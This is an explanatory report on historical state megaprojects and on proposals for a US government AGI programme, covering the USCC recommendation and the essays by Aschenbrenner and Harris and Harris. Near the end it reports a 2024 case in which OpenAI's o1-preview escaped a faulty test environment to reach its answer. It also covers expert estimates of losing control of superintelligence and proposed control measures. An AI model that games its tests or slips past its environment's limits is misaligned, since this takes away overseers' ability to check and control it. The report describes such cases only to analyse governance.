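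Congress abolished the corporation in December 1985, with effect from April 1986. A House bill in June 1985 had already criticized its "unreasonable and excessive personnel and administrative costs" and slow progress, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Accountability was fairly effective here because Congress had set a target in barrels and could see how few were produced, though taxpayers still had to cover the losses on Great Plains.

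### Operation Warp Speed, 2020

Jacobs and Armstrong (2020) reported the existence of Operation Warp Speed on 30 April 2020 in *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine*, describing it as a "Manhattan Project-style effort". Some officials were then trying to talk Trump out of a short deadline for fear of a faulty vaccine, according to KFF Health News' press round-up *Trump’s ‘Operation Warp Speed’ Aims To Accelerate Vaccine Development Against Advisers’ Warnings*. Trump announced the programme in the Rose Garden on 15 May, calling it a scientific and industrial effort "unlike any our country has seen since the Manhattan Project" (The Daily Signal's *‘Operation Warp Speed’ Seeks COVID-19 Vaccine by January*).

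The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense ran Operation Warp Speed together. Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, became chief adviser. General Gustave Perna, who commanded the Army's supply organisation, became chief operating officer. Health Secretary Alex Azar, Defense Secretary Mark Esper and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, sat on the board that oversaw them. Slaoui and Perna divided the work much as Oppenheimer and Groves had, but they did not command the companies that made the vaccines.

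The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, was responsible for deciding whether a vaccine was safe, and neither of them had a say in that. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *COVID-19 and Vaccines* lists Peter Marks as the programme's first scientific lead for vaccines while he was also running the FDA centre that would judge them. He soon gave up the Warp Speed role.

Officials created Warp Speed without a dedicated law, using existing powers and the money and looser contracting rules in the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020. The budget started at $10 billion and reached about $18 billion by October, according to Akarinohon's *Operation Warp Speed*, an online reference article.

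The programme backed six vaccine candidates using three different technologies, so that one failure would not end the effort. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes this as a way to reduce risk. Groves's supervisors had similarly funded several ways of making bomb material at once in 1942. The vaccine companies also overlapped some clinical trial phases with each other or with animal studies, though GAO found that they otherwise followed traditional practice.

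Making doses before anyone knew whether they worked saved the most time. The U.S. Army's *Operation Warp Speed on track for end-of-year vaccine delivery* quotes Perna telling senators in June that expanding manufacturing before FDA approval was a "considered risk" that the government had to be prepared to take. If a candidate failed its trials, the government would lose money but no time.

Companies took the programme's money on different terms. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only once Pfizer had made them and the FDA had authorised the vaccine (BioWorld's *Operation Warp Speed*). Pfizer bore the risk that the vaccine would fail but had a guaranteed buyer if it succeeded. Other companies, such as Moderna, also received federal money for research and trials.

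The government could also have its suppliers' orders filled ahead of others. By December 2020 the two departments had given priority to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, according to FDAnews' *GAO*. Shortages still caused delays, and one factory waited four to twelve weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had run the Manhattan Project, supervised construction at vaccine plants.

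CIDRAP's *Trump taps new team to develop, deploy COVID-19 vaccine* reported Operation Warp Speed's target of 300 million doses by January 2021 on the day it was announced. A plan from the month of the announcement scheduled the first 100 million for November. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December. By 31 January the two companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target (Craven (2021), in *GAO*).

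Operation Warp Speed missed its target date but delivered a vaccine seven months after Trump announced the programme. His officials had earlier suggested that a vaccine would take a year to eighteen months. The programme was only partly responsible for that speed, because Moderna and BioNTech had both started work on their vaccines in January 2020, and BioNTech developed its vaccine mostly with private and German money. Federal orders and early manufacturing probably did more to get doses to Americans quickly than to produce the science.

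### Warp Speed's contracts and critics

Federal agencies paid for much of the work through "other transaction agreements". These are exempt from the usual procurement rules, so the agency and the company can negotiate terms from what GAO called a "blank sheet of paper". The CARES Act also removed some requirements to report on them to Congress. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that the defence, health and homeland security departments had committed at least $12.5 billion through these agreements by March 2021, for vaccines and other pandemic needs. Seven vaccine agreements accounted for $8.9 billion of this.

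The federal contracts database was misleading about this spending. It listed $7.2 billion as going to a single management firm, Advanced Technology International, which had passed nearly all of it on to five drug companies in amounts of $450 million to $2 billion each. The departments had also failed to label at least $1.6 billion as pandemic spending. GAO pointed out that Congress and the public had no way to track the agreements other than the database.

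GAO was also concerned about the firm's influence, because such management firms can do work very close to awarding contracts, and two departments' policies did not require closer oversight of that work. GAO made 14 recommendations, of which the departments accepted 11. The Pentagon resisted paying for changes to the database, saying it was unlikely to use such agreements in future emergencies, but GAO disagreed. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) reports that Homeland Security rejected two of the recommendations.

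These were serious faults in the records, but they came to light while the programme's contracts were still running. GAO published its first full report on Warp Speed in February 2021, nine months after the Rose Garden announcement, whereas no outside auditor examined the Manhattan Project's plutonium injections for decades.

Dissent was also easier than it had been at Los Alamos, which Rotblat left in silence. Rick Bright, who led the health agency that handled Warp Speed's contracts, lost his post in April 2020. He said he had resisted "efforts to fund potentially dangerous drugs promoted by those with political connections", and he told a House committee about it in May.

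The vaccine makers did get one protection similar to DuPont's. Under a 2005 law, people injured by the vaccines could sue the makers only for wilful misconduct. Otherwise, they had to apply to a federal compensation fund.

### What separated the results from the disappointments

The table compares the Manhattan Project and its four successors on the conditions that people most often use to explain success.

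| Programme | Single defined product | Known scientific basis | Government as buyer | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Ahead of Germany | Two bombs dropped in August 1945 |
| Cancer programme | No | No | No | None | No general cure |
| Project Independence | No | In part | No | 1980 | About half of petroleum imported in 1979 |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | No, mainly guarantees | 1987 and 1992 | Contracts for 9,500 of 500,000 barrels a day |
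| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Mostly | Yes | January 2021 | Two vaccines, with a fifth of the doses on time |

Five cases cannot prove much, and the conditions for success are easy to choose after seeing which efforts succeeded. Still, some conditions explain the results better than others.

The Trinity explosion showed that the plutonium bomb worked, and trials with tens of thousands of volunteers showed that the vaccines did. There was no comparable test of success against cancer, which is a large group of diseases, or of energy independence, which depended on the behaviour of the whole economy.

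When the two successful projects began, the science was less settled than it seems now. The first controlled chain reaction was less than four weeks old when Roosevelt approved the full bomb programme, and no regulator had licensed the type of vaccine that Pfizer and Moderna made. But there were good reasons to expect that at least one route would work, and enough money to try several. Nixon's cancer programme had much less evidence behind it. He cited the discovery that more than 110 viruses could cause cancer in animals, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers.

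The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is the most instructive failure because it had a defined product, a working technology, a deadline and billions of dollars, but no guaranteed customer. The Army did not need to sell the atomic bomb, whereas synthetic oil had to compete with ordinary oil and became a bad investment when the price fell. Cutler and his colleagues had foreseen this. They wanted the government to pay for plants to stand idle when oil was cheap, as insurance against the next crisis, but Congress had lost interest in the idea by 1985.

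The economist Hans Landsberg, writing in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, instead thought the production target was the main mistake. A single plant making 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and used untested equipment, and the law required the equivalent of ten within seven years. In his view, Congress should have paid for a few plants to learn from them. He also blamed the managers, who thought of themselves as investment bankers. Both explanations can be true, since a programme designed for learning would have suffered less when oil became cheap.

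A deadline seems to matter least. Operation Warp Speed missed its deadline and still succeeded, and politicians set the dates for energy independence and synthetic fuel with little evidence that anyone could meet them.

### Which conditions AGI meets

AGI is not clearly a single defined product, as the US-China commission's wording showed, and researchers have not agreed on a test that would show it had been built, as Trinity did for the bomb. A narrower goal, such as a system that can do a specified kind of research without help, would be easier to judge, but it is not what most advocates mean by AGI.

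Many people at the frontier developers expect to reach AGI by extending their current methods with more computing power and better training, while other researchers think something important is still missing. AGI resembles the bomb in 1942 if the first group is right, and is closer to cancer in 1971 if the second is. A government could hedge by funding several approaches, as Warp Speed did, but it would lose that advantage if it merged the laboratories into one project.

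Frontier AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, and investors have given them enormous sums. Proxmire's objection to synthetic fuel was that private firms would already be spending their own money on it if it made commercial sense. AI companies are already spending their own money, so AGI is unlikely to fail for lack of customers the way synthetic fuel did. But their spending also makes it harder to say what public money would add. The government could most plausibly offer the kind of help it gave vaccine makers, such as priority for scarce supplies, along with protection against theft.

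The proposed AGI project has no deadline either. Its advocates want the United States to reach AGI before China, much as Vannevar Bush wanted the bomb before Germany, which turned out to be much further behind than he thought.

Warp Speed also had an outside body, the FDA, that could refuse to let its vaccines be used. Companies had made millions of doses before December 2020, but the FDA could have kept them all in storage. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no comparable legal power over an AI model.

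## The US-China Commission's 2024 recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to join a race to AGI. The commission did not specify a director, budget or deadline, and Congress did not take up the idea.

### An advisory commission

Congress created the commission in October 2000, while it was deciding whether to grant China permanent normal trade relations. Commissioner Mike Kuiken said in the interview *The China Commission's Report* that legislators approved the trade measures but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. The four party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three members.

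The commission can hold hearings and make recommendations, but it cannot fund a programme or give orders to an agency, and Congress does not have to reply. It held six public hearings and heard 59 expert witnesses for its *2024 Report to Congress* (USCC, 2024). All twelve members voted for the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each felt about AGI.

Some press coverage did not clearly distinguish the commission from Congress. Valverde (2024), in *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*, reported that Congress was considering a large research programme, although only its advisory commission had proposed one.

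### What the commission asked for

In the first of its 32 recommendations, the commission asked Congress to create and pay for a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. By its demanding definition, AGI would have to outdo the best human minds at every task. The commission listed two specific actions:

- Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and money to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". The pace and scale should suit "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".
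- Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project gets national priority.

Leading in AI is a different goal from acquiring AGI, since the United States could lead every rival without having AGI. By the commission's own account, it already led in AI models. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that would surpass anything China had created, which American companies had arguably achieved before the programme was proposed. "Acquiring" is also the Pentagon's usual word for buying, so the commission may have expected a company to build AGI and the government to buy it.

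Federal agencies mostly spend money that Congress approves one year at a time. A multiyear contract commits an agency to buy for several years, and the agency usually has to compensate the supplier if it cancels. Such contracts would help a company that needs a guaranteed customer before it builds a data centre, but they would also make the programme more expensive for a later Congress to stop.

### How a DX rating works

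The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of other orders at private firms. Under the rules for industrial goods, an order can carry one of two ratings, DO or DX. A supplier must fill a DO order before any ordinary commercial order, and a DX order before both. Most Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a DX rating, and they have reserved it for a few urgent programmes. In 2007, for example, Robert Gates gave one to mine-resistant trucks for the war in Iraq.

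Suppose a company can deliver 100,000 AI chips between January and March. It has promised 80,000 to a cloud company and 20,000 to the Navy under a DO-rated order. A laboratory working for the AGI project then places a DX-rated order for 50,000 chips, to be delivered by the end of March.

1. The chip company has to accept the order, because it can make that many chips in time.
2. It sets aside 50,000 chips for the laboratory and 20,000 for the Navy. The cloud company gets 30,000 instead of 80,000 and cannot claim damages for the delay.
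3. The chip company puts the same rating on its orders for memory and other parts, and its suppliers in the United States have to put those orders first too.
4. If a second project laboratory asks for 60,000 chips by the same date under a DX rating, the chip company cannot push back the first laboratory's order. It has to refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

The company still makes only 100,000 chips. The Act also does not bind factories abroad. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the same report, the USCC observed that American firms such as Nvidia design the most advanced chips but Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them. Nvidia could move the laboratory to the front of its queue, and TSMC's Arizona plant would have to cooperate, but the Pentagon could not compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan to do so.

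A DX rating is valuable because few orders have one. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include chips, servers, cooling equipment and power transformers, and AI companies already buy most of the advanced chips. If every leading laboratory's orders had the rating, none of them would gain an advantage over the others. Universities, hospitals, other manufacturers and the Pentagon's less urgent programmes would lose out.

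### Who would have run the programme

The table applies the six questions about control to the recommendation.

| Question | What the commission specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Congress sets up the programme | Who would decide how to use AGI |
| Who directs? | The executive branch signs contracts, and the defense secretary issues the rating | Which department or person would run the programme |
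| Who pays? | Congress | How much, and whether the public would own any of the results |
| Who may know? | Nothing | Whether the work would be secret, and from whom |
| Who can stop the work? | Nothing | Whether anyone could halt it on safety grounds |
| Who answers for it? | Nothing | Who would report to whom, and what would happen after a failure |

Some of the commission's other recommendations were much more precise. On export controls, it asked for a senior official to coordinate policy and a task force that would have its own budget and staff and report to the national security adviser. It also wanted the Commerce Department to give congressional committees the details within 30 days of licensing any export to a blacklisted company. On biotechnology, it named the health department as the body that would approve Chinese involvement in American firms.

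Congress could have filled in these details in a bill, but they determine who controls an AGI project. Aschenbrenner's essays, published five months earlier, had at least proposed a chain of command and secure sites.

### The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI

The commission's technology chapter describes a Chinese government determined to lead in AI. In 2017 it published a plan to do so by 2030. By one estimate, state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014. The government was moving data centres to western provinces where energy is cheap, and about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. Of almost 2,000 contracts the Chinese military awarded over eight months in 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI, most often for autonomous vehicles.

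These facts are evidence that China is racing for chips, computing power and military uses of AI, but not that it is racing to AGI. The commission mentioned AGI only in the recommendation, not in its survey of Chinese chips, computing, models, data and military purchases. It described a 2024 "AI+" initiative to spread digital technology through the existing economy, which is a different goal from building AGI.

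The commission also found that the United States was ahead. Experts it cited put China about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Chinese firms trailed American ones in AI by at least two years. The commission said China was held back partly by "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system", though the same report recommends a state programme for the United States.

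On the day the recommendation came out, Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about AI and geopolitics, accused the commission of calling for a militarised race to superintelligent AI on thin evidence. The technology chapter largely supports his criticism. It also contains mistakes that an AI specialist would probably have caught, such as calling OpenAI's model "ChatGPT-3" and stating that generative models "transmit algorithms into text".

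Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the idea to Reuters, saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. If AGI would give its first owner a large advantage, the United States has a reason to want it whether or not China is racing to build it, much as Bush argued about atomic power in 1942. But Helberg would still need to explain why American companies, which were already ahead, would not build it first without a state programme. Palantir sells software to the military, so it could expect to benefit from larger federal AI contracts.

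Later evidence has mostly weakened the case for a race between states. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to put AI to practical use. Luong (2026), one of the commission's own analysts, reached a compatible view in *Two Loops*, which describes a strategy of releasing cheap models that anyone can download, so that wide use leads to improvements and then to even wider use. Some Chinese companies do want AGI, including DeepSeek, whose founder Liang Wenfeng has called it the company's goal. These companies' ambitions do not amount to a national programme, though they could become one.

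### How much money a state project would add

*How big could an AI Manhattan project get*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates the Manhattan Project's peak yearly cost at 0.4 per cent of the American economy. Epoch put the modern equivalent at about $122 billion a year. The same share of the late 2026 economy, roughly $32 trillion, would be about $128 billion.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest far more than that. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, from figures compiled by the Financial Times, that their planned capital spending for the year totaled about $725 billion.

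| Spending in one year | Share of the US economy | Amount at late-2026 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $256 billion |
| Four companies' plans for 2026 | 2.3% | $725 billion |

Epoch AI also estimated how much computing a national project could buy if it spent Apollo's share of the economy, $244 billion a year, for three years. At the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, each dollar buys about 22 billion calculations per second. Running the machines for 100 days would allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations, thousands of times more than OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Epoch thought this would put AI training about two years ahead of schedule.

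The total in Epoch's scenario is $732 billion, almost exactly what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort on AGI, because their money also pays for ordinary cloud services, advertising systems and buildings abroad, and none of them would use all its machines to train one model. A state project could pool computers that rival firms now use separately. That would be a real advantage if AGI depends mainly on the size of a single training run, but a smaller one if it depends on trying many ideas.

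Apart from money and pooling, the government could offer classified data, protection against theft and faster permits for power stations. It could also require companies to share safety methods or to slow down together. In its AGI recommendation, the commission asked for priority but for none of these measures. Priority would mostly move chips from one American AI company to another, though it might help more with scarce electrical equipment.

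In 2024 the commission wanted the government to pay AI companies to develop AI faster. By August 2026 Congress was hearing about a different problem, how to spread the wealth these companies create. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses whether the government might do this by owning part of them.

### What became of the recommendation

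Congress had not established the programme by the end of 2026. Its closest step was the defence authorisation act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee studies the subject but does not build anything.

The commission's priorities changed. Its 2025 report led with a proposal to combine the government's tools of economic pressure in a single federal body, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has chapters on China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. Randall Schriver and Kuiken, the chair and vice chair, had both voted for the 2024 report.

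Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised the new AI recommendations, which did not include an AGI programme. The commission now wanted independent security reviews before anyone used Chinese open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, in critical infrastructure or other sensitive work. It also wanted companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers needed. That would pursue one aim of the DX rating, a secure supply of chips for the United States, without giving government orders priority.

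The same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by committee chairmen that defined the competition in yet another way. The chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. They recommended building an American alternative. A public programme could do this, but it would have to give the models away, so it could hardly keep them as secret as the Manhattan Project kept the bomb.

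The elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses, made a state-led race to AGI even less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales and the industry's ties to the White House. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI, but some future chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both houses, like the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. He lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea.

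## Essays that propose a government AGI project

Five months before the US-China commission called for a government AGI project, Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay that made the idea widely known. In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a small firm that advises American officials on AI risk, set out what such a project would need in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Aschenbrenner mostly argues that the state will take charge, while Harris and Harris work through practical problems, such as who would guard the data centres and when the work should stop.

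### A forecast before a proposal

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on ways to control AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He had earlier written a memo criticising the company's security.

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whichever administration is in office. He calls this main claim "not normative, but descriptive".

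He expects this to happen in steps. AI companies use more computing power every year, and with each leap in ability, more scientists, executives and officials become convinced that AGI is near. Then a frightening event leads officials in Washington to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. AI might help a novice make a biological weapon or hack critical systems on its own, or officials might discover Chinese spies in the laboratories.

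Aschenbrenner cites Covid and the atomic bomb as precedents. In late February 2020 almost nobody took the epidemic seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of GDP. Leo Szilard's early warnings about the bomb also met with disbelief. The government gave Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for his research and began a serious effort only after most of the scientists came to think a bomb was possible.

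Neither precedent is as close as he suggests. He dates the full-scale bomb effort to December 1941, but Roosevelt approved the full programme only a year later, even though the country was at war. Covid spending largely replaced income that people had lost when businesses closed, whereas investors were already paying for AI.

The forecast also supports his recommendation. He argues that if a government project is coming anyway, it should start a couple of years early so that officials have time to learn the subject, secure the laboratories and merge them. Someone who doubts that the state will take over has less reason to accept this and would first need to be convinced that a state project is better than the alternatives.

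### Merged laboratories under contract

Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between the AI laboratories, the big cloud companies and the government, perhaps set up through defence contracts. He thinks outright nationalisation is possible but does not expect it. The laboratories would join more or less voluntarily, much as they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

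Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian versions. His example is Boeing, which built the B-29 and later bombers for the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

He likens the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But Boeing hands over a finished aircraft and the Air Force decides when to fly it, whereas an AI company's staff can use a model as soon as they have trained it. The Pentagon can also choose between aircraft makers, while a merged AI laboratory would have no American rival, so the government would find it hard to threaten to take its business elsewhere.

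Aschenbrenner concedes part of this in his first footnote. He writes that private firms help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one, and he therefore calls his own version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. His version would also be more private than the wartime project, in which DuPont and Union Carbide ran plants for Groves but the government owned the plants and the Army held the bombs.

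### Spies, chief executives and old institutions

Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of espionage alone is almost enough to justify the project. On the current course, he says, China can steal both the model weights and the research insights behind them, and probably no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort. Guarding the data centres and vetting the researchers would require the intelligence agencies. However, these agencies could also protect several companies that the government did not direct.

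His second argument is that superintelligence will be the most powerful military weapon in existence, at least at first, and that the chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government. In a footnote he adds that the executive would not need the employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. He considers it an "enormous civilizational achievement" that the government has the biggest guns.

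Aschenbrenner then argues that American institutions have a long record of limiting government power, while the AI laboratories' own governance arrangements failed their first test. Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a long critique of the essay, that this test was OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and the board reinstated him within five days.

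The footnote about employees weakens this argument. If AI could replace the staff who might refuse a chief executive's order, it could also replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a president's. The old checks worked because the government needed many people's cooperation, and Aschenbrenner does not explain what would take their place. He may still be right that a president would be safer than a chief executive, since courts and elections would remain. But the long record of these institutions is weaker evidence than he assumes of how well they would restrain a government that has superintelligence.

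He also argues that competition will push the laboratories to cut corners on safety. For example, the United States might want to give up part of its lead by delaying a training run for three months, and rival companies would struggle to agree to that. He thinks regulation would be too slow, because officials would have to make urgent decisions from ambiguous data. He is not confident that a government project would handle this well either, but he considers leaving it to start-ups close to "praying for the best".

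He suggests a pact like the Quebec Agreement with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the main NATO countries, and expects these allies to provide useful checks on American power. The wartime precedent is discouraging, because Britain consented to the bombing of Japan with little discussion and Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946.

He would offer other countries a different deal, modelled on the Atoms for Peace programme and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for giving up their own projects and accepting limits on dangerous uses. Uranium and plutonium are hard to make, which helps governments enforce the nuclear treaty. Dubach objects that nothing comparable limits AI, because model weights can be copied and rivals can learn methods from published papers.

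### What the footnotes say about Congress

Aschenbrenner discusses accountability mostly in a footnote. He writes that "Congress—even the Vice President!—didn't know about the Manhattan Project", and that the country probably should not repeat this. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

He is partly wrong about the history. Henry Wallace, who was vice president until January 1945, helped set policy on the bomb, though his successor, Harry Truman, received no full briefing until he became president. Seven leaders of Congress also knew about the bomb from 1944. But the footnote is right that Congress as a whole voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

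Senate confirmation would improve on the Manhattan Project, where neither Groves nor Oppenheimer faced a Senate vote on his post. But confirmation happens once, before the work starts. Senators would still need to find out what the officials did afterwards, with most of the researchers in a sealed building. Aschenbrenner does not say who in Congress would receive reports or whether they could discuss them with anyone.

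He leaves the design of the checks and balances open and says that hardly anyone has worked on it. In his last footnote he asks people who study American research institutions to work out how to make the project effective. He considers this the most important question in AI policy, yet most of his chapter is about why the project will happen.

### How Gladstone gathered its evidence

The State Department hired Gladstone AI in November 2022 to study the risks of advanced AI. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* says that the four-person firm interviewed more than 200 people for the report it published in March 2024. That June, The Washington Times reported the firm's findings from inside the laboratories, including that researchers were running experiments on laptops without proper supervision.

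For their 2025 study, Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, laboratory researchers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also spoke to officials from dozens of government departments and agencies. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators and asked them how they would attack it.

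They published a redacted version and varied the length of the blacked-out passages so that readers could not guess the missing words. According to Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they said the full text had circulated in the White House.

Outsiders can check only some of the evidence because most of the witnesses are anonymous. Harris and Harris found many of them through their own contacts, who may have been more worried than their colleagues. They include some dissent, such as a former OpenAI researcher who told them that the company fully understood the threat of espionage but did not care, because it expected only a minor penalty.

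### What they found in the laboratories and data centres

Harris and Harris say that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. This is a judgement by former officials, not a list of proven thefts, but Harris and Harris also cite public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. They think China may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, because the law limits what American agencies may collect on American companies.

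The essays' most specific account of a security failure comes from a former OpenAI researcher. He described one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights off its servers unnoticed. He said managers left the flaws open for months after staff reported them, and he did not know whether anyone had fixed them since.

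The data centres were also vulnerable. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a $2 billion site, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris say protection against that attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Replacing foreign parts would be much harder. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's supply of a small chip that monitors servers and keeps working when they are switched off, so an attacker who controlled the chip would be hard to detect.

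Researchers can also carry secrets in their heads. According to the people interviewed, some insights that could make training ten times more efficient take ten minutes to explain. A senior researcher said that well over half of the research staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and many were Chinese citizens. Harris and Harris, who describe the Chinese state pressuring such people through their relatives, want faster and more thorough vetting than the government's, continuous monitoring of staff, and searches of personal phones and laptops.

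This would be hard on innocent staff, especially those of Chinese descent. The authors acknowledge that it would slow the work and exclude some of the best researchers. They recommend expanding an existing scheme that lets the national laboratories employ foreigners. The wartime project relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, and some of the spies it missed at Los Alamos, such as Theodore Hall, were American.

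Some of their remedies do not require a state project. The government could send the laboratories regular warnings about threats, and the National Security Agency could test their defences. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, also describes a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to give American laboratories the option of reaching Security Level 5 by about 2028. That level would protect model weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers.

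But several teams told Harris and Harris that they did not think existing data centres could be upgraded that far. If they are right, someone has to build new ones, which strengthens the case for government money.

### Who would run and stop the Gladstone project

Harris and Harris would put the Department of Energy in charge because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation. It also runs the laboratories that the Manhattan Project left behind. However, most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run a frontier AI project from day to day. The department would therefore leave the technical work to AI companies, as its partners, and supervise the project, closely watching security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

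Some proponents doubt that the government could pay for the whole project. In 2025 the big cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure, equal to nearly a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Under their plan, investors would keep paying for more capable models and would share the profits from any that the project judged safe to sell. The government would pay for security, research on controlling the models, and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

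The profit-sharing would create a conflict of interest, because the project would decide which models were safe to sell while its investors waited for their share of the profits. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both made weapons and set the limits on workers' exposure to radiation. Harris and Harris also ask Congress for "no-year" money, which an agency can keep and spend in later years. They admit that Congress would give up some of its power by agreeing to this.

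They took control of the AI itself more seriously than Aschenbrenner did. Twelve current or former laboratory researchers gave them estimates of the chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence, and most of the answers fell between 10 and 80 per cent. They also cite a documented case from 2024, in which OpenAI's o1-preview model found an unintended way out of a faulty test environment to get the answer it was looking for. They propose:

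- several leaders, each responsible for a different aspect of the project, who would all have to approve a training run likely to produce a weapon;
- a full-time official for AI control, with some authority over development and a direct line to the project's leaders;
- protection for researchers who contradict their managers;
- an oversight team that talks to researchers directly, because some laboratories had used their policy staff to filter what the government heard;
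- a ban on anyone using a highly persuasive model alone.

Groves's committee depended on him for much of its information, and an official filed Szilard's petition without passing it on. Direct access to the researchers might have helped with both problems.

The authors say that the project must be able to halt if there is a serious security breach, the evidence suggests that the AI will be too hard to control, or oversight is failing. They do not say who would give the order. They also call for a race with China, and warn that the pressure of the race will tempt leaders to dismiss ambiguous signs of danger. They propose slowing China down through active operations so that the United States can stop without falling behind. They redacted most of the details and acknowledged that such operations risk escalation.

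### The two proposals compared

| Question | Aschenbrenner | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The government, with Congress voting the money | Several leaders jointly on major steps, under elected officials |
| Who directs? | An unnamed head of a merged laboratory | The Energy Department supervises, and the companies do the technical work |
| Who pays? | Congress, in trillions | Investors for capabilities, Congress for security and oversight |
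| Who may know? | Vetted staff at a secure site, and Congress to some extent | Cleared staff and an oversight team with direct access to them |
| Who can stop the work? | Not specified | Someone must be able to, on three grounds, but they do not say who |
| Who answers for it? | Officials confirmed by the Senate | Project leaders, to elected officials, by means still to be designed |

The essays differ most on existing institutions. Aschenbrenner trusts the American system of government because it has lasted. Harris and Harris admire it too, but write that its checks "weren't built to handle the extreme power" of superintelligence. They worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could become more powerful than any leader in history. That worry is a better reason to design new checks than anything in Aschenbrenner's chapter, though Harris and Harris mostly list questions the designers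 would have to answer.

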